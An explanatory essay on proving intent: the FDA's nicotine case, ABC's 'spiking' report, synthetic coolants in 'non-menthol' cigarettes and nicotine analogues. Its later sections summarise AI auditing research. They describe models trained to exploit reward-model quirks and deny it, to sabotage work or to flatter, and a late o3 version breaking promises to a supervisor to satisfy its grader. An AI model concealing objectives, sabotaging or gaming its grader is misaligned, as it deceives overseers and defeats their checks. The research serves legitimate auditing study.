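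Smokeless tobacco is an even clearer example. Laboratory tests could show that moist snuff for beginners was less alkaline than other snuff, and so released less free nicotine in the mouth. Surveys showed that use among males aged 18 to 19 rose from 0.5 percent in 1970 to 7.5 percent in 1991. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention thought the pattern of use supported the idea that young people started on weak brands and moved to strong ones. This evidence did not prove that anyone had planned this progression, but a vice president of United States Tobacco, the largest maker, had called its low-nicotine Skoal Bandits "the introductory product" and spoken of "a normal graduation process".

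### How much the documents added

If the FDA was right that foreseeable effects or actual use could each prove intent, it did not strictly need the documents. Comparing the evidence it had at three dates helps test whether it needed them.

| Way to prove intent | When the FDA refused ASH | March 1994 | August 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable effects | No major health organisation had called nicotine addictive | Nearly all the leading ones had | Much the same |
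| Actual use | No figures on how many smokers were addicted | Strong evidence that most people who tried to quit failed | Studies putting addiction at 77 to 92 percent of smokers |
| Makers' statements, research and actions | Nothing in the petitions | Patents, a few memos, measurements of Merit | Three decades of company papers and statements from former employees |

Most of the change after March 1994 was in the last row of the table. In 1988, the Surgeon General had concluded that nicotine in cigarettes was addictive, and a coalition of health groups had asked the government to regulate tobacco. If foreseeable addiction had been enough in practice to establish intent, the FDA could have acted then. It didn't, and Kessler still considered the evidence of intent incomplete in 1994.

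The documents seem to have mattered more than the FDA implied in its legal argument. They let the agency argue that the companies had the purpose in the ordinary sense of the word. Otherwise, it would have been asking judges to treat knowledge as purpose while it reversed its own long-standing policy. But some of the delay was surely political, and the FDA opened its formal investigation before the large collections of documents appeared.

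### "Day One" and the word "spiking"

Reporters had also been looking into nicotine. On 28 February 1994, the day the FDA's formal investigation began, ABC's *Day One* broadcast a report called "Smoke Screen". The activist who had pitched the story wrote in an ACSH article that the FDA released Kessler's letter the previous Friday because the programme was about to air. In his testimony, Kessler instead credited the FDA's own preliminary work and a request from members of Congress. The two accounts are compatible, but each gives more credit to its author's own side.

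ABC's programme was right on its main point, that factories put nicotine back into reconstituted sheet after removing it. According to *Up in Smoke* (Shepard, 1995), the companies did not dispute this, but it was news to officials and consumers. ABC wanted to know why the companies put the nicotine back at all.

The trouble came from how ABC described it. Its correspondent John Martin asked a Reynolds scientist why the company was "artificially spiking" its cigarettes with nicotine. Philip Morris took "spiking" to mean adding more nicotine than tobacco naturally contains. ABC later said it had meant putting back what the factory had removed. But the programme showed lorries leaving a dock in New Jersey, and records that Philip Morris had received thousands of gallons of alcohol mixed with nicotine in the 1980s. Many viewers would have concluded that the company was buying nicotine to strengthen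 its cigarettes, even though Martin mentioned the companies' reply that the mixture left only a tiny amount of nicotine.

ABC also had some tobacco filler tested by Bogdan Prokopczyk of the American Health Foundation. He found a surprisingly high level of nicotine and said on air that the most likely explanation was that "some nicotine has been added". He later testified that he had since realised the levels were within the normal range for reconstituted tobacco. His measurement may have been accurate, but he hadn't known how much nicotine to expect in reconstituted tobacco when no extra had been added.

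A former Reynolds manager, whom ABC disguised and nicknamed "Deep Cough", said on the programme that companies could make extracts with 1, 5 or 50 percent nicotine. Like the patents, this was evidence of what companies could do. In parts of the interview that ABC did not broadcast, the manager repeatedly denied that companies were boosting nicotine, and also denied that they added it to help keep smokers addicted. Viewers should have heard these denials, although one manager's word would not have settled either question.

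Philip Morris sued ABC for $10 billion. In August 1995 ABC settled, apologised and reportedly paid $15 million in legal fees. According to *ABC's Apology* (Shepard, 1995), the network agreed that it had wrongly reported that Philip Morris added "significant amounts" of nicotine from outside sources. Shepard pointed out that the programme had never explicitly said this. ABC did not withdraw its suggestion that companies used reconstituted tobacco to control nicotine and keep people smoking. Philip Morris continued to deny that suggestion.

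The apology made even the narrower dispute look more one-sided than it was. In court papers, Philip Morris acknowledged that it had used tobacco extracts from outside suppliers in one American brand, Merit, but said it had used none since the end of 1993, two months before the broadcast. This doesn't show that the extracts added a significant amount of nicotine, and the lawsuit never publicly resolved that question. After the settlement, a judge ordered the return of thousands of pages of sealed company records, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *ABC-Philip Morris Libel Suit Still Smolders*.

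ABC was largely right that companies controlled nicotine, but it emphasised a mechanism that Philip Morris could deny. The company would have found it much harder to sue over a report that it used higher-nicotine tobacco in its lightest Merit, which Campbell acknowledged to Congress six weeks later.

### The industry's objections

The companies' main legal objection was that only a maker's promotional claims could establish a product's intended use. Under that rule, the FDA should have ignored every internal memo and the evidence on addiction. The rule has some appeal because everyone can read an advertisement, so a company would know in advance whether it was selling a drug. If private papers count, two identical cigarettes could differ in legal status because one maker's scientists wrote more candid memos.

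The FDA answered that Congress had written "intended", not "promoted", and that its own regulations required it to consider what a maker knew. It added that a company could otherwise sell a potent amphetamine for "pleasure" and escape regulation by never mentioning the drug's effects. This is a strong reply for a product that contains a known drug. For an inactive product, such as mineral water, advertising may be the only evidence of an intended drug use, and the FDA accepted that claims were crucial in such cases. Its argument that cigarette advertisements promising "satisfaction" made implied drug claims was weaker, because people also get satisfaction from food.

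The companies also said they intended only to "meet the preferences of adult smokers". The FDA replied that most smokers prefer a cigarette with enough nicotine to sustain their addiction, so satisfying them means supplying a drug. This argument relies on what customers want, which the FDA had already offered as a separate way to prove intent. To show that a blender who followed taste tests was thinking about addiction, the agency still needed the research and the memos.

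The companies won on an objection unrelated to nicotine. They argued that Congress had passed separate laws for tobacco and had never meant the FDA to regulate it.

### The Supreme Court, the racketeering case and the 2009 law

On 21 March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled against the FDA by five votes to four. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the majority, reasoned that the drug law requires products to be safe for their intended use. The FDA had found cigarettes extremely dangerous, so in the majority's view it would have had to ban them if it regulated them. But Congress had plainly expected cigarettes to stay on sale. Since 1965 it had passed six laws about tobacco and health, while the FDA repeatedly told Congress that it had no authority over cigarettes sold without health claims.

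The majority decided the case on what Congress had intended and did not reject the FDA's evidence about the companies' intent. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, thought cigarettes met the definition of a drug and that the law gave the FDA enough freedom to regulate them without banning them.

A court later examined the companies' conduct in a racketeering case that the Department of Justice brought in 1999, in which David Kessler testified. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler, who is not related to him, found that the major companies had defrauded the public for decades. She also found that they had designed cigarettes to deliver enough nicotine to create and sustain addiction, and had falsely denied controlling it. An appeals court upheld most of her decision in 2009, and from late 2017 the companies had to publish statements saying that cigarette makers had intentionally designed cigarettes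 to deliver that much nicotine. Her findings are stronger support than the FDA's determination, because the FDA had been both investigator and judge, while the companies could cross-examine witnesses at a long trial.

Congress removed the need to prove intent in 2009, when it passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. The FDA can now regulate a cigarette because it is a tobacco product, whatever its maker intended the nicotine to do. Companies must also give the agency new documents about the health and behavioural effects of their products. The agency may require companies to lower nicotine, but not to zero, and it may not ban cigarettes altogether.

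The FDA has been slow to use its power over nicotine. It announced plans for a limit in 2018, dropped them in 2019 and revived them in 2022, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigarette Nicotine Cuts Proposed in Last-Minute FDA Rule*. In January 2025, days before a change of president, it published *Tobacco Product Standard for Nicotine Yield of Cigarettes* (FDA, 2025), a proposed rule meant to make cigarettes less addictive. The rule would limit nicotine to 0.70 milligrams per gram of tobacco, according to a summary in PolicyRisk's *Tobacco Product Standard for Nicotine Yield of Cigarettes* (2025). Regular Merit had 14.6 milligrams per gram when the FDA tested it in 1994, about twenty times the proposed limit.

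The rule would limit nicotine content, despite the word "yield" in its title, so a company could not comply by adding ventilation holes. Any competent laboratory could test a purchased pack against the limit without knowing the blend or why the company chose it.

The proposed limit on nicotine in cigarettes is not in force. Public comments were due by 15 September 2025, and the tobacco industry opposed the proposal. A federal regulatory agenda has since listed it among the FDA's completed actions, although the agency had not made it final. Jamie Tam, a tobacco researcher at Rutgers, said in Bloomberg Government's *Tobacco Industry Fights Biden’s Proposed Cigarette Nicotine Cut* that the limit might be "de-prioritized for the current term" but could return later.

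## Synthetic coolants in "non-menthol" cigarettes: a case where testing the product worked

A California law banning shops from selling most flavoured tobacco, including menthol cigarettes, took effect on 21 December 2022. R.J. Reynolds stopped supplying its menthol Camels and Newports to the state and began marketing new versions the same day, in similar packs marked "non-menthol". Within five months, university chemists reported that several of the new cigarettes contained WS-3, a synthetic substance that makes smoke feel cool without smelling of mint.

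Reynolds did not deny using WS-3, or that it felt cool. It denied that coolness was a flavour.

Menthol activates TRPM8, a receptor on nerve cells that normally responds to cold. The cool feeling makes harsh smoke easier to inhale, which is one reason health officials think menthol helps people start smoking. In the 1970s the British shaving company Wilkinson Sword altered the menthol molecule, hoping to keep the coolness without irritating the skin and eyes. One of the results was WS-3. *How a cigarette maker quietly replaced menthol* (Van Paridon, 2024) reports that cigarette makers were interested immediately but feared they would have to pay for safety testing.

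### What the chemists bought and measured

Sven-Eric Jordt, a biochemist at Duke University, suspected that the "non-menthol" cigarettes contained the synthetic coolant WS-3 before anyone had published a test. Jewett and Baumgaertner (January 2023) reported in the New York Times that he had found it in Reynolds's ingredient records for Camel Crisp and Newport EXP. Reynolds listed each brand's ingredients on its website, which no American cigarette company did in 1994.

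Jordt and colleagues at Duke and Yale then ran two tests on the new cigarettes. In one, they washed tobacco extracts over human cells that carried the TRPM8 receptor and measured the calcium inside the cells, which rises when a coolant activates the receptor. They repeated the test with a drug that blocks TRPM8 to check that the signal came from the receptor. In the other, they analysed the tobacco, paper, filters and flavour capsules using gas chromatography–mass spectrometry, which separates a mixture and identifies each substance in it.

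Jabba, Erythropel and colleagues posted the first results in May 2023, in *Synthetic Cooling Agent and Candy Flavors in California-marketed "non-Menthol" Cigarettes*. The peer-reviewed version appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* on 9 October and covered nine products from California and Massachusetts, which had banned menthol cigarettes in 2020. Four contained WS-3, all made by Reynolds, according to Duke Health's *Menthol Ban Looming, Cigarette Makers Turn to Synthetic Substitutes*. These four activated the receptor more strongly than the menthol versions did.

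Newport's green "non-menthol" variety and Camel Crisp were among the cigarettes that contained WS-3. In *From cool to non-cool*, Jabba, Erythropel and colleagues (2026) reported 1.26 milligrams per cigarette in the 2023 Newport. Extract from that cigarette raised the calcium signal by 60 percent, compared with 39 percent for a menthol Newport, though a smoker wouldn't necessarily feel one and a half times as much coolness. The "non-menthol" version of Kool, by then an ITG brand, contained no coolant.

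The capsules contained neither WS-3 nor menthol, but some contained vanillin, ethyl vanillin and anethole, which tastes of aniseed. Jordt said this showed that companies were ignoring the federal ban on flavours such as vanilla. The chemistry alone doesn't prove this, because the law bans a "characterizing" flavour, and finding vanillin in a capsule doesn't show how strongly the smoke tastes of it.

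A second group, from Roswell Park Comprehensive Cancer Center in Buffalo and the University of Southern California, bought ten types of cigarette in California and their counterparts in New York, where menthol was still legal. They tested them for menthol and 15 other coolants. Page, Paul and Leigh reported 1.24 to 1.97 milligrams of WS-3 per cigarette in four of the California types and none in the New York ones. One California cigarette, Maverick in a green box, still contained menthol.

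Both groups measured WS-3 in the cigarettes, not how much of it a smoker inhaled. That difference mattered a great deal with ammonia, but it matters less here because Reynolds itself said that WS-3 "imparts a cooling sensation".

### Why it took months and not decades

Jordt had studied menthol and synthetic coolants for about 15 years, and WS-3 was already used in vaping. *Differences in "minty" flavor compound and synthetic cooling agent presence* found it in 11 of 104 menthol and mint samples from 2019. With this knowledge and Reynolds's ingredient records, the chemists could check for one chemical instead of searching through thousands.

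They could also compare their readings with known samples of WS-3. Chemists need such a reference standard to identify a substance confidently and measure it accurately. Food and cosmetics companies had used WS-3 for decades, so it was not secret like Y-1, whose seed Brown & Williamson and its partners controlled.

Tobacco does not naturally contain WS-3, so someone must have added it. By contrast, a chemist who finds ammonia in a cigarette has to work out how much would have been there anyway. The Roswell Park group had the same difficulty with dihydroxyacetone, which is both cooling and sweet. They found it in every cigarette from both states, so its presence could not distinguish the new California products. The amount of WS-3 was also hard to dispute, since 1.26 milligrams is about 125 times the smallest amount Jabba and colleagues could detect.

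The chemists also had older menthol cigarettes for comparison. A perfect control would have been an identical cigarette without the coolant, but the chemists only wanted to know whether Reynolds had replaced one coolant with another, and a menthol Newport was good enough for that. They could also test the coolant's effect on a known receptor in a dish of cells, without taking blood from smokers.

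A less familiar coolant would have been harder to identify. *The tip of the iceberg*, a 2026 survey, lists 228 cooling agents and reports finding receptor data for only 34. A laboratory that searches for a handful by name could miss the rest. The cell test partly makes up for this because it responds to anything in the extract that activates TRPM8, even if chemists haven't identified it.

### Whether coolness is a flavour

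The 2022 law banned any "distinguishable taste or aroma" other than tobacco's. Measuring WS-3 therefore did not settle whether the cigarettes were illegal, and the state's first action against them did not rely on chemistry. On 25 April 2023, three weeks before the first results came out, the attorney general's office told Reynolds that several of its new products were presumptively flavoured. The law allows that presumption when a maker suggests a flavour through words, colours or images. The California Department of Justice's *Notice of Determination 23-04-A5* (2023), the letter about Newport, cited packs that looked like menthol packs and promotions aimed at menthol smokers.

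Reynolds sued in May. In its *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2023), it argued that WS-3 has no taste or smell at the concentrations it used. It pointed out that every pack carried the words "non-menthol", and that the FDA had authorised the products with their characterizing flavour recorded as "None". It also complained that the attorney general had not tried to find out what the cigarettes tasted like, and that Costco, which accounted for over 18 percent of their California sales, had stopped stocking them.

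The company's reading of "taste or aroma" was reasonable, because scientists can distinguish cooling from taste even though people may say that mint tastes cool. A Reynolds flavour scientist testified before the board of health in Chelsea, Massachusetts, which had fined shops for selling the cigarettes, that WS-3 activates only temperature receptors, not those for taste or smell. Lawyers helping the city replied that flavour is the whole experience the brain puts together, and the board agreed. It waived the fines, but the cigarettes left Chelsea's shops.

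No laboratory could resolve that disagreement, because both sides accepted the same facts about WS-3. A legislature can avoid it by choosing a rule that a laboratory is able to check. Van Paridon describes several from other countries:

| Place | What the rule prohibits | What a laboratory would need to find |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2022 | A taste or aroma other than tobacco | What people can taste or smell |
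| California, from 2025 | Also a cooling sensation that an ordinary consumer can notice | A coolant, and enough of it to feel |
| Germany | Coolants on a list, including the WS compounds | A listed substance |
| Belgium and the Netherlands | Any additive that can activate TRPM8 | An additive that activates the receptor |
| Canada | Any additive not on an approved list | An additive missing from the list |

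Compliance with the German rule is the easiest to test, but the rule gives companies a reason to use a coolant that isn't on the list. The Belgian and Dutch rules would cover a new coolant only if it works through TRPM8. Canada's rule covers every substitute in principle, but to enforce it, a laboratory might have to identify an additive that nobody had told it to look for.

*Calif updates state ban on sales of flavored tobacco products* (2024) reports that California changed its definition, starting in January 2025, to include "a cooling sensation distinguishable by an ordinary consumer". That March, Reynolds introduced two "non-menthol" Newports. Its website no longer listed WS-3 as an ingredient but still listed "Natural & Artificial Flavors", which could have covered another coolant.

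This time, outsiders learned something from testing that they could not learn from the ingredient list. Jabba and colleagues bought the cigarettes around San Francisco and Alameda. The green box had kept its old colour and design. The researchers tested for seven coolants and found none above 10 micrograms per cigarette, and the extracts had no measurable effect on the receptor. Both tests could have missed traces, but probably not enough for a smoker to notice.

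California has since required makers to apply to have a product put on an official list of unflavoured tobacco, and anything missing from the list counts as flavoured, according to Tobacco Reporter's *California Publishes First Unflavored Tobacco List*. The FDA proposed a national menthol ban in 2022 but shelved it after companies campaigned against it, as The Examination's *How Big Tobacco flooded the FDA with public comments* (2026) describes.

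### Nicotine analogues and their labels

Some vaping companies replaced the nicotine itself. In 2023, American shops began selling e-cigarettes with 6-methylnicotine, a synthetic molecule that differs from nicotine by one small group of atoms. Sellers advertised them as "PMTA exempt", meaning they did not need the FDA's premarket review for new tobacco products. According to *Introduction of nicotine analogue-containing oral pouch products in the United States*, 6-methylnicotine was at least three times as potent as nicotine in animal and laboratory studies, but its effects on people were still unknown.

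Sellers again helped chemists identify the ingredient. Its trade name was Metatine, but a website devoted to it gave the full chemical name. *An electronic cigarette pod system delivering 6-methyl nicotine, a synthetic nicotine analog* explains that this is another name for 6-methylnicotine. Researchers later searched patents and trademarks to find more products. Others tested e-cigarettes with 6-methylnicotine and detected no nicotine, according to HealthDay's *Artificial Sweetener Neotame Found in Most E-Cigarettes*. "Nicotine-free" could therefore be literally true of a product that acted much like nicotine, just as "non-menthol" was true of a Newport with WS-3.

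The amounts on the labels were another matter. *Nicotine Analogues in Oral Pouch Products and Associated Marketing Claims* reports tests of 15 pouches, bought in April 2025, that users hold in the mouth. These are some of the results:

| Pouch | 6-methylnicotine on label (mg) | Amount found (mg) | Found, as share of label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sett wintergreen, weaker | 3 | 0.31 | 10.3% |
| Sett wintergreen, stronger | 6 | 0.61 | 10.2% |
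| Str8up wintergreen | 12 | 1.98 | 16.5% |
| Hippotine guava | 15 | 0.62 | 4.1% |
| Hippotine wintergreen | 25 | 1.05 | 4.2% |

The labels did not even show which pouch was stronger. The Hippotine pouch labeled 25 milligrams contained about half as much 6-methylnicotine as the Str8up pouch labeled 12 milligrams.

The shares are so steady within each brand that careless mixing is an unlikely explanation. The makers may have printed the weight of a diluted ingredient instead of the weight of the 6-methylnicotine in it, or they may have exaggerated. The measurements fit both explanations, and a purchase order or a recipe would probably show which is correct.

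California extended its flavour ban to nicotine analogues in January 2025. The California Department of Justice's *Restrictions on Flavored Tobacco Products* (2024) listed Spree Bar e-cigarettes and Hippotine pouches among the products the change probably covered.

### Why the makers chose these substances

The chemical tests for WS-3 gave more evidence of the manufacturer's purpose than the tests of Merit had. They found the coolant in California cigarettes but not in their New York counterparts, which is hard to explain unless Reynolds was using it to replace menthol. Reynolds wrote in its complaint that it introduced the new styles at the same time as it withdrew its menthol cigarettes, which is consistent with that explanation.

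Reynolds sent customers a flier that read "California, We've Got You Covered" and promised "a new fresh twist". Researchers who visited 11 shops around Los Angeles found that the large chains were discounting the new cigarettes, sometimes to $1 a pack, according to Roswell Park's *Studies Reveal How Tobacco Industry May Try to Get Around Proposed FDA*. Jordt also told Van Paridon that the FDA had cleared the cigarettes with coolants in 2020 as substantially equivalent to menthol ones. If so, Reynolds had prepared its replacement about two years before California's ban took effect.

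Reynolds's purpose in making the cigarettes feel cool is less clear. The company may only have wanted to keep customers who liked the feeling, or it may also have wanted to make smoking easier for beginners or nicotine more rewarding. The title of a 2026 study, *Synthetic cooling agents enhance nicotine reinforcement and mesolimbic dopamine signaling*, states that coolants can make nicotine more rewarding, but a result from 2026 is not evidence of what Reynolds knew in 2020. The company's own product research from that time would be much better evidence.

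Packaging may also suggest mint when a cigarette contains no coolant. In a survey summarised by NAQC, a consortium of services that help smokers quit, researchers showed each of 10,217 people advertisements or packs for two of four "non-menthol" products. For all four products, including two varieties of Kool, respondents aged 13 to 17 were more likely than older ones to expect a minty taste.

The sellers of 6-methylnicotine were more open about their reasons. A company that advertises a product as exempt from FDA review is publicly stating one advantage of leaving out the nicotine.

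## An AI model trained with a hidden objective: what auditors found with different access

People who analysed cigarettes could rarely check their guesses about a maker's methods until company files came out. AI researchers can test their auditing methods more directly by training a model to have a hidden objective, giving it to auditors who don't know the objective, and seeing who finds it.

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, produces text by calculating with its weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets through training. The training data are the text, examples and ratings used in that training. Fine-tuning is further training, usually much shorter, that changes how an existing model behaves. Someone with only a chat window can do black-box testing, which means sending in text and reading the replies. An auditor with the weights can also fine-tune a copy of the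 model or study its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

### A model trained to please a flawed judge

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran such an experiment in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025). They based the objective on a real problem. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second AI model that scores answers in place of human raters. If the reward model has a quirk, training can teach the chatbot to exploit it.

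Anthropic researchers trained their model on documents describing 52 supposed quirks, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, answers that recommend films, and numbers with needless decimal places. They then trained it to exploit the quirks and not to admit this when asked.

"Objective" here means a general pattern that predicts what the model will do in new cases. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download. Like Marks's group, they trained the model to exploit all but five of the quirks. The model exploited those five too, although its training included only documents about them and no examples of exploiting them. This is fairly good evidence of a common objective behind the separate habits.

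An auditor could notice the chocolate by asking the model for a few recipes, but to win the game, they had to work out that the chocolate, the films and the decimal places all had the same cause.

### Who found it

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated Anthropic's model found the objective. Four teams are too few to show much about how access affects success. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 20 to 99 percent, and teams differ in skill as well as in tools. If one team has less access than the others and exactly one team fails, there is a one-in-four chance that they are the same team even if access makes no difference.

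People also can't play the same auditing game twice, because they already know the answer. Anthropic therefore replaced them with AI agents, language models that use tools on their own. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that a single agent solved the game 13 percent of the time when it could chat with the model, search the training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. Agents tended to stick to an early hypothesis, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42 percent.

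If each agent succeeds 13 percent of the time, at least one of four independent agents would succeed about 43 percent of the time. Anthropic pooled results from many agents, so a large part of the difficulty was probably recognising the right answer among the wrong ones. The company had also used this game while developing the agents, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to the auditors' success. The search had an unusual advantage because the training data included documents that described the quirks. This was a bit like giving the FDA a searchable copy of Philip Morris's files. An objective that arose by accident would rarely come with a written description.

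Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a tool that turns a model's activations into readable sentences. The company tested the tool on an auditing game it had used before. Agents with the tool beat the baselines and could succeed without the training data, according to an article in the online journal Transformer Circuits Thread.

Black-box methods gave mixed results on the hidden objective. In Anthropic's experiment, having the model write the user's side of a conversation revealed information about the quirks in 1.2 percent of samples, and having it complete a third-person description of the assistant did so in 11.4 percent. On the Llama copy, both rates fell to nearly zero after the model was trained not to confess.

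Sheshadri and colleagues ran each method only 100 times. A method that works 1.2 percent of the time would find nothing in about 30 percent of 100-run tests, so the copy may have been no harder than the original for the first method, though it was clearly harder for the second.

The researchers also found an internal feature of the Llama model that became active when the model exploited a quirk. It was active on chemistry terms too. The researchers already knew what they were looking for, and they were unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

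### When auditors know that something is hidden

Players in an auditing game know there is probably something to find. Before Jeffrey Wigand's tip, the FDA had no particular reason to look for a high-nicotine plant in Brazil. Auditors in experiments often start with a similar hint. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), the instructions told the auditing agents to look for a preferential bias, but not what the bias favoured. Such a hint rules out much of what auditors would otherwise have to search.

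A better test includes models with no hidden objective. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three of five versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic. A human auditor with an automated testing agent had two hours to sort them and got all five right, a result that coin flips would produce one time in 32.

The audit relied on the models' behavior, so it is a success for black-box testing. But the auditor knew to look for sabotage, and nobody had trained the models to hide it. The company could also test the models on realistic versions of its own internal work, where the sabotage was most common. An outside auditor would have found those tasks harder to imagine, although the models also sabotaged some unrelated coding tasks.

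The automated agent flagged only one saboteur in its overall results. It had correctly flagged individual conversations with the other two, but its summaries and averages, which covered thousands of conversations, hid that evidence. The human auditor found that evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. The auditor did not entirely clear the two harmless models, and said only that each had a less than 50 percent chance of being a saboteur.

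### The case against black-box audits

The dispute over how much access auditors need is older than these games. In 2021 Google told European lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system, such as input and output testing, than direct access to its source code. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, called that claim unsubstantiated and argued the opposite.

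Their main point was that a model can receive far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so black-box tests can show that a failure exists but can't guarantee that none does. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. They argued that a thousand neutral answers would be reassuring, but that the evidence would be stronger if a classifier with access to the model's internal representations could not predict whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal.

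Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see "outside-the-box" information, such as code, training data and the results of internal tests. An auditor could use it to trace a problem to a decision the developer made. To protect trade secrets, auditors could run their tools on the developer's servers without copying the weights, or work at its offices, as nuclear inspectors do at power plants.

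Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, gave black-box testing more credit because it provides evidence about the actual system, works on any kind of model, is easy to repeat, and carries less risk than handing over the weights. They called black-box access the minimum for an informative audit and left open when auditors need more. This is compatible with Casper's position, since the minimum for an informative audit may not be enough for a rigorous one.

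Some later evidence supports Casper. In a 2025 game, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Searching the training data was valuable in Anthropic's game, which also supports the argument for outside-the-box information. The evidence on weights is more mixed. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers still decide what access outside auditors get and often allow only black-box testing.

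### Success rates on AuditBench

AuditBench is a set of 56 models for comparing auditing tools. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and hostility to AI regulation. They made four versions of each, using two ways of planting the behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. These are some of the overall results:

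| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Needs the weights? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, from a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Simulated user messages, with a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Chosen first words for the model's answer, with a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three methods, without a helper | No | 34.5–35.0% |
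| Altered activations meant to make the model more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

The best methods worked without access to the models' weights. Five tools that read or altered activations helped with one of the four groups of models and hurt with two. On average, their results were within half a percentage point of those from ordinary chat.

Agents that could feed the model raw text never did so in two-thirds of their runs, whereas the helper model automatically produced many varied prompts. The honesty tool did harm because it often produced confessions to faults the models didn't have, which sent the agents after false leads.

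Results varied widely by behaviour. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, and no tool that used the weights helped. But when the model generated user messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. For hostility to AI regulation, the agent identified the behaviour on one version in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 14 with the best tool that used activations, and 15 with the best black-box tools.

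The black-box scores call for some caution, because raw text continuation may have worked so well by resembling the way some of the models were trained. It succeeded 86.6 and 82.6 percent of the time on the two groups of models, out of four, that had learned their behaviour from documents. On the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

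"Black-box" also includes methods most users can't use. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) counts partly written user messages as a black-box method but notes that this is not standard access. For someone with an ordinary chat window, the 35.5 percent in the first row of the table is the closer figure.

Even that figure overstates the agent's success, because it could make ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. In a real audit, nobody would know which guess was right, and the agent would make ten guesses about a harmless model too.

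Better tools have since strengthened the case for giving auditors access to weights. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a new honesty tool that found 83 to 91 percent of the hidden behaviours in the two document-trained groups. The original honesty tool had found 35 to 39 percent, and an agent without one found 42 to 44 percent. The new scores are about the same as those for raw text continuation on the same groups. AuditBench's first results therefore probably reflect the limits of early 2026 tools more than any limit on what auditors can learn from weights.

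### Behaviour that nobody planted

Planted behaviour may be unusually easy to find for auditors who have the model's weights. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied odd behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's model Gemma misread a short piece of computer code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code's two inputs were named "max" and "min", which wrongly suggested a range. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

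Outside chemists could not make otherwise identical Marlboros with and without ammonia, but anyone who can query a model can change one detail of a prompt and run it again. Researchers did this thousands of times, then asked another AI model to predict which changes would matter. Its predictions were no better with three tools for reading activations than with the conversation alone, although all three had been useful in earlier auditing games.

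The researchers suggest that fine-tuning a quirk into a model leaves a concept in the activations that would not normally be there. An auditor can look for it much as chemists looked for WS-3, which tobacco does not naturally contain. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, so it is more like ammonia, which tobacco does naturally contain. The tools tended to show both the cause and the behaviour but almost never the connection between them.

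This result is limited in scope. Karvonen and colleagues excluded tools that alter activations, since those come close to running the experiment itself, and they chose questions that could be answered by changing the prompt. Auditors most need the weights for questions that can't be answered that way, such as whether a model behaved well because it had internally recognised a test.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined two public sets of test models in *How to train your model organism* and found that how researchers plant a behaviour also affects which tools seem to work. A tool's score on planted behaviour therefore may not predict how well it will work on an ordinary model.

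### One model at different stages of training

Like a single pack of Marlboro, a finished AI model doesn't show outsiders how it changed over time, because developers normally release it without the versions they saved during training. For *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), researchers from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had access to such versions of OpenAI's o3. They wanted to know whether training had taught the model to satisfy its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, at the expense of what its developers wanted.

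Ordinary testing can't distinguish a model that follows the grader from one that follows the developers, because both give the same answers when the grader rewards what the developers want. The same difficulty arose with the nicotine in Merit Ultima.

The researchers separated the two explanations by changing what the model had learned about the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool in a coding task that it could finish only by breaking the promise.

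| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Stating opposite preferences in each set of documents was important because, in early trials where the documents described only one party's preference, models sometimes attributed that preference to everyone else.

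The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They measured the effect in log-odds, so that rates near 0 or 100 percent would not hide a change:

gap = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

Here p₁ is how often the model used a style when the grader preferred it, and p₂ is how often it did so when the other party preferred it. For the promises, the same formula gives a gap of about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one.

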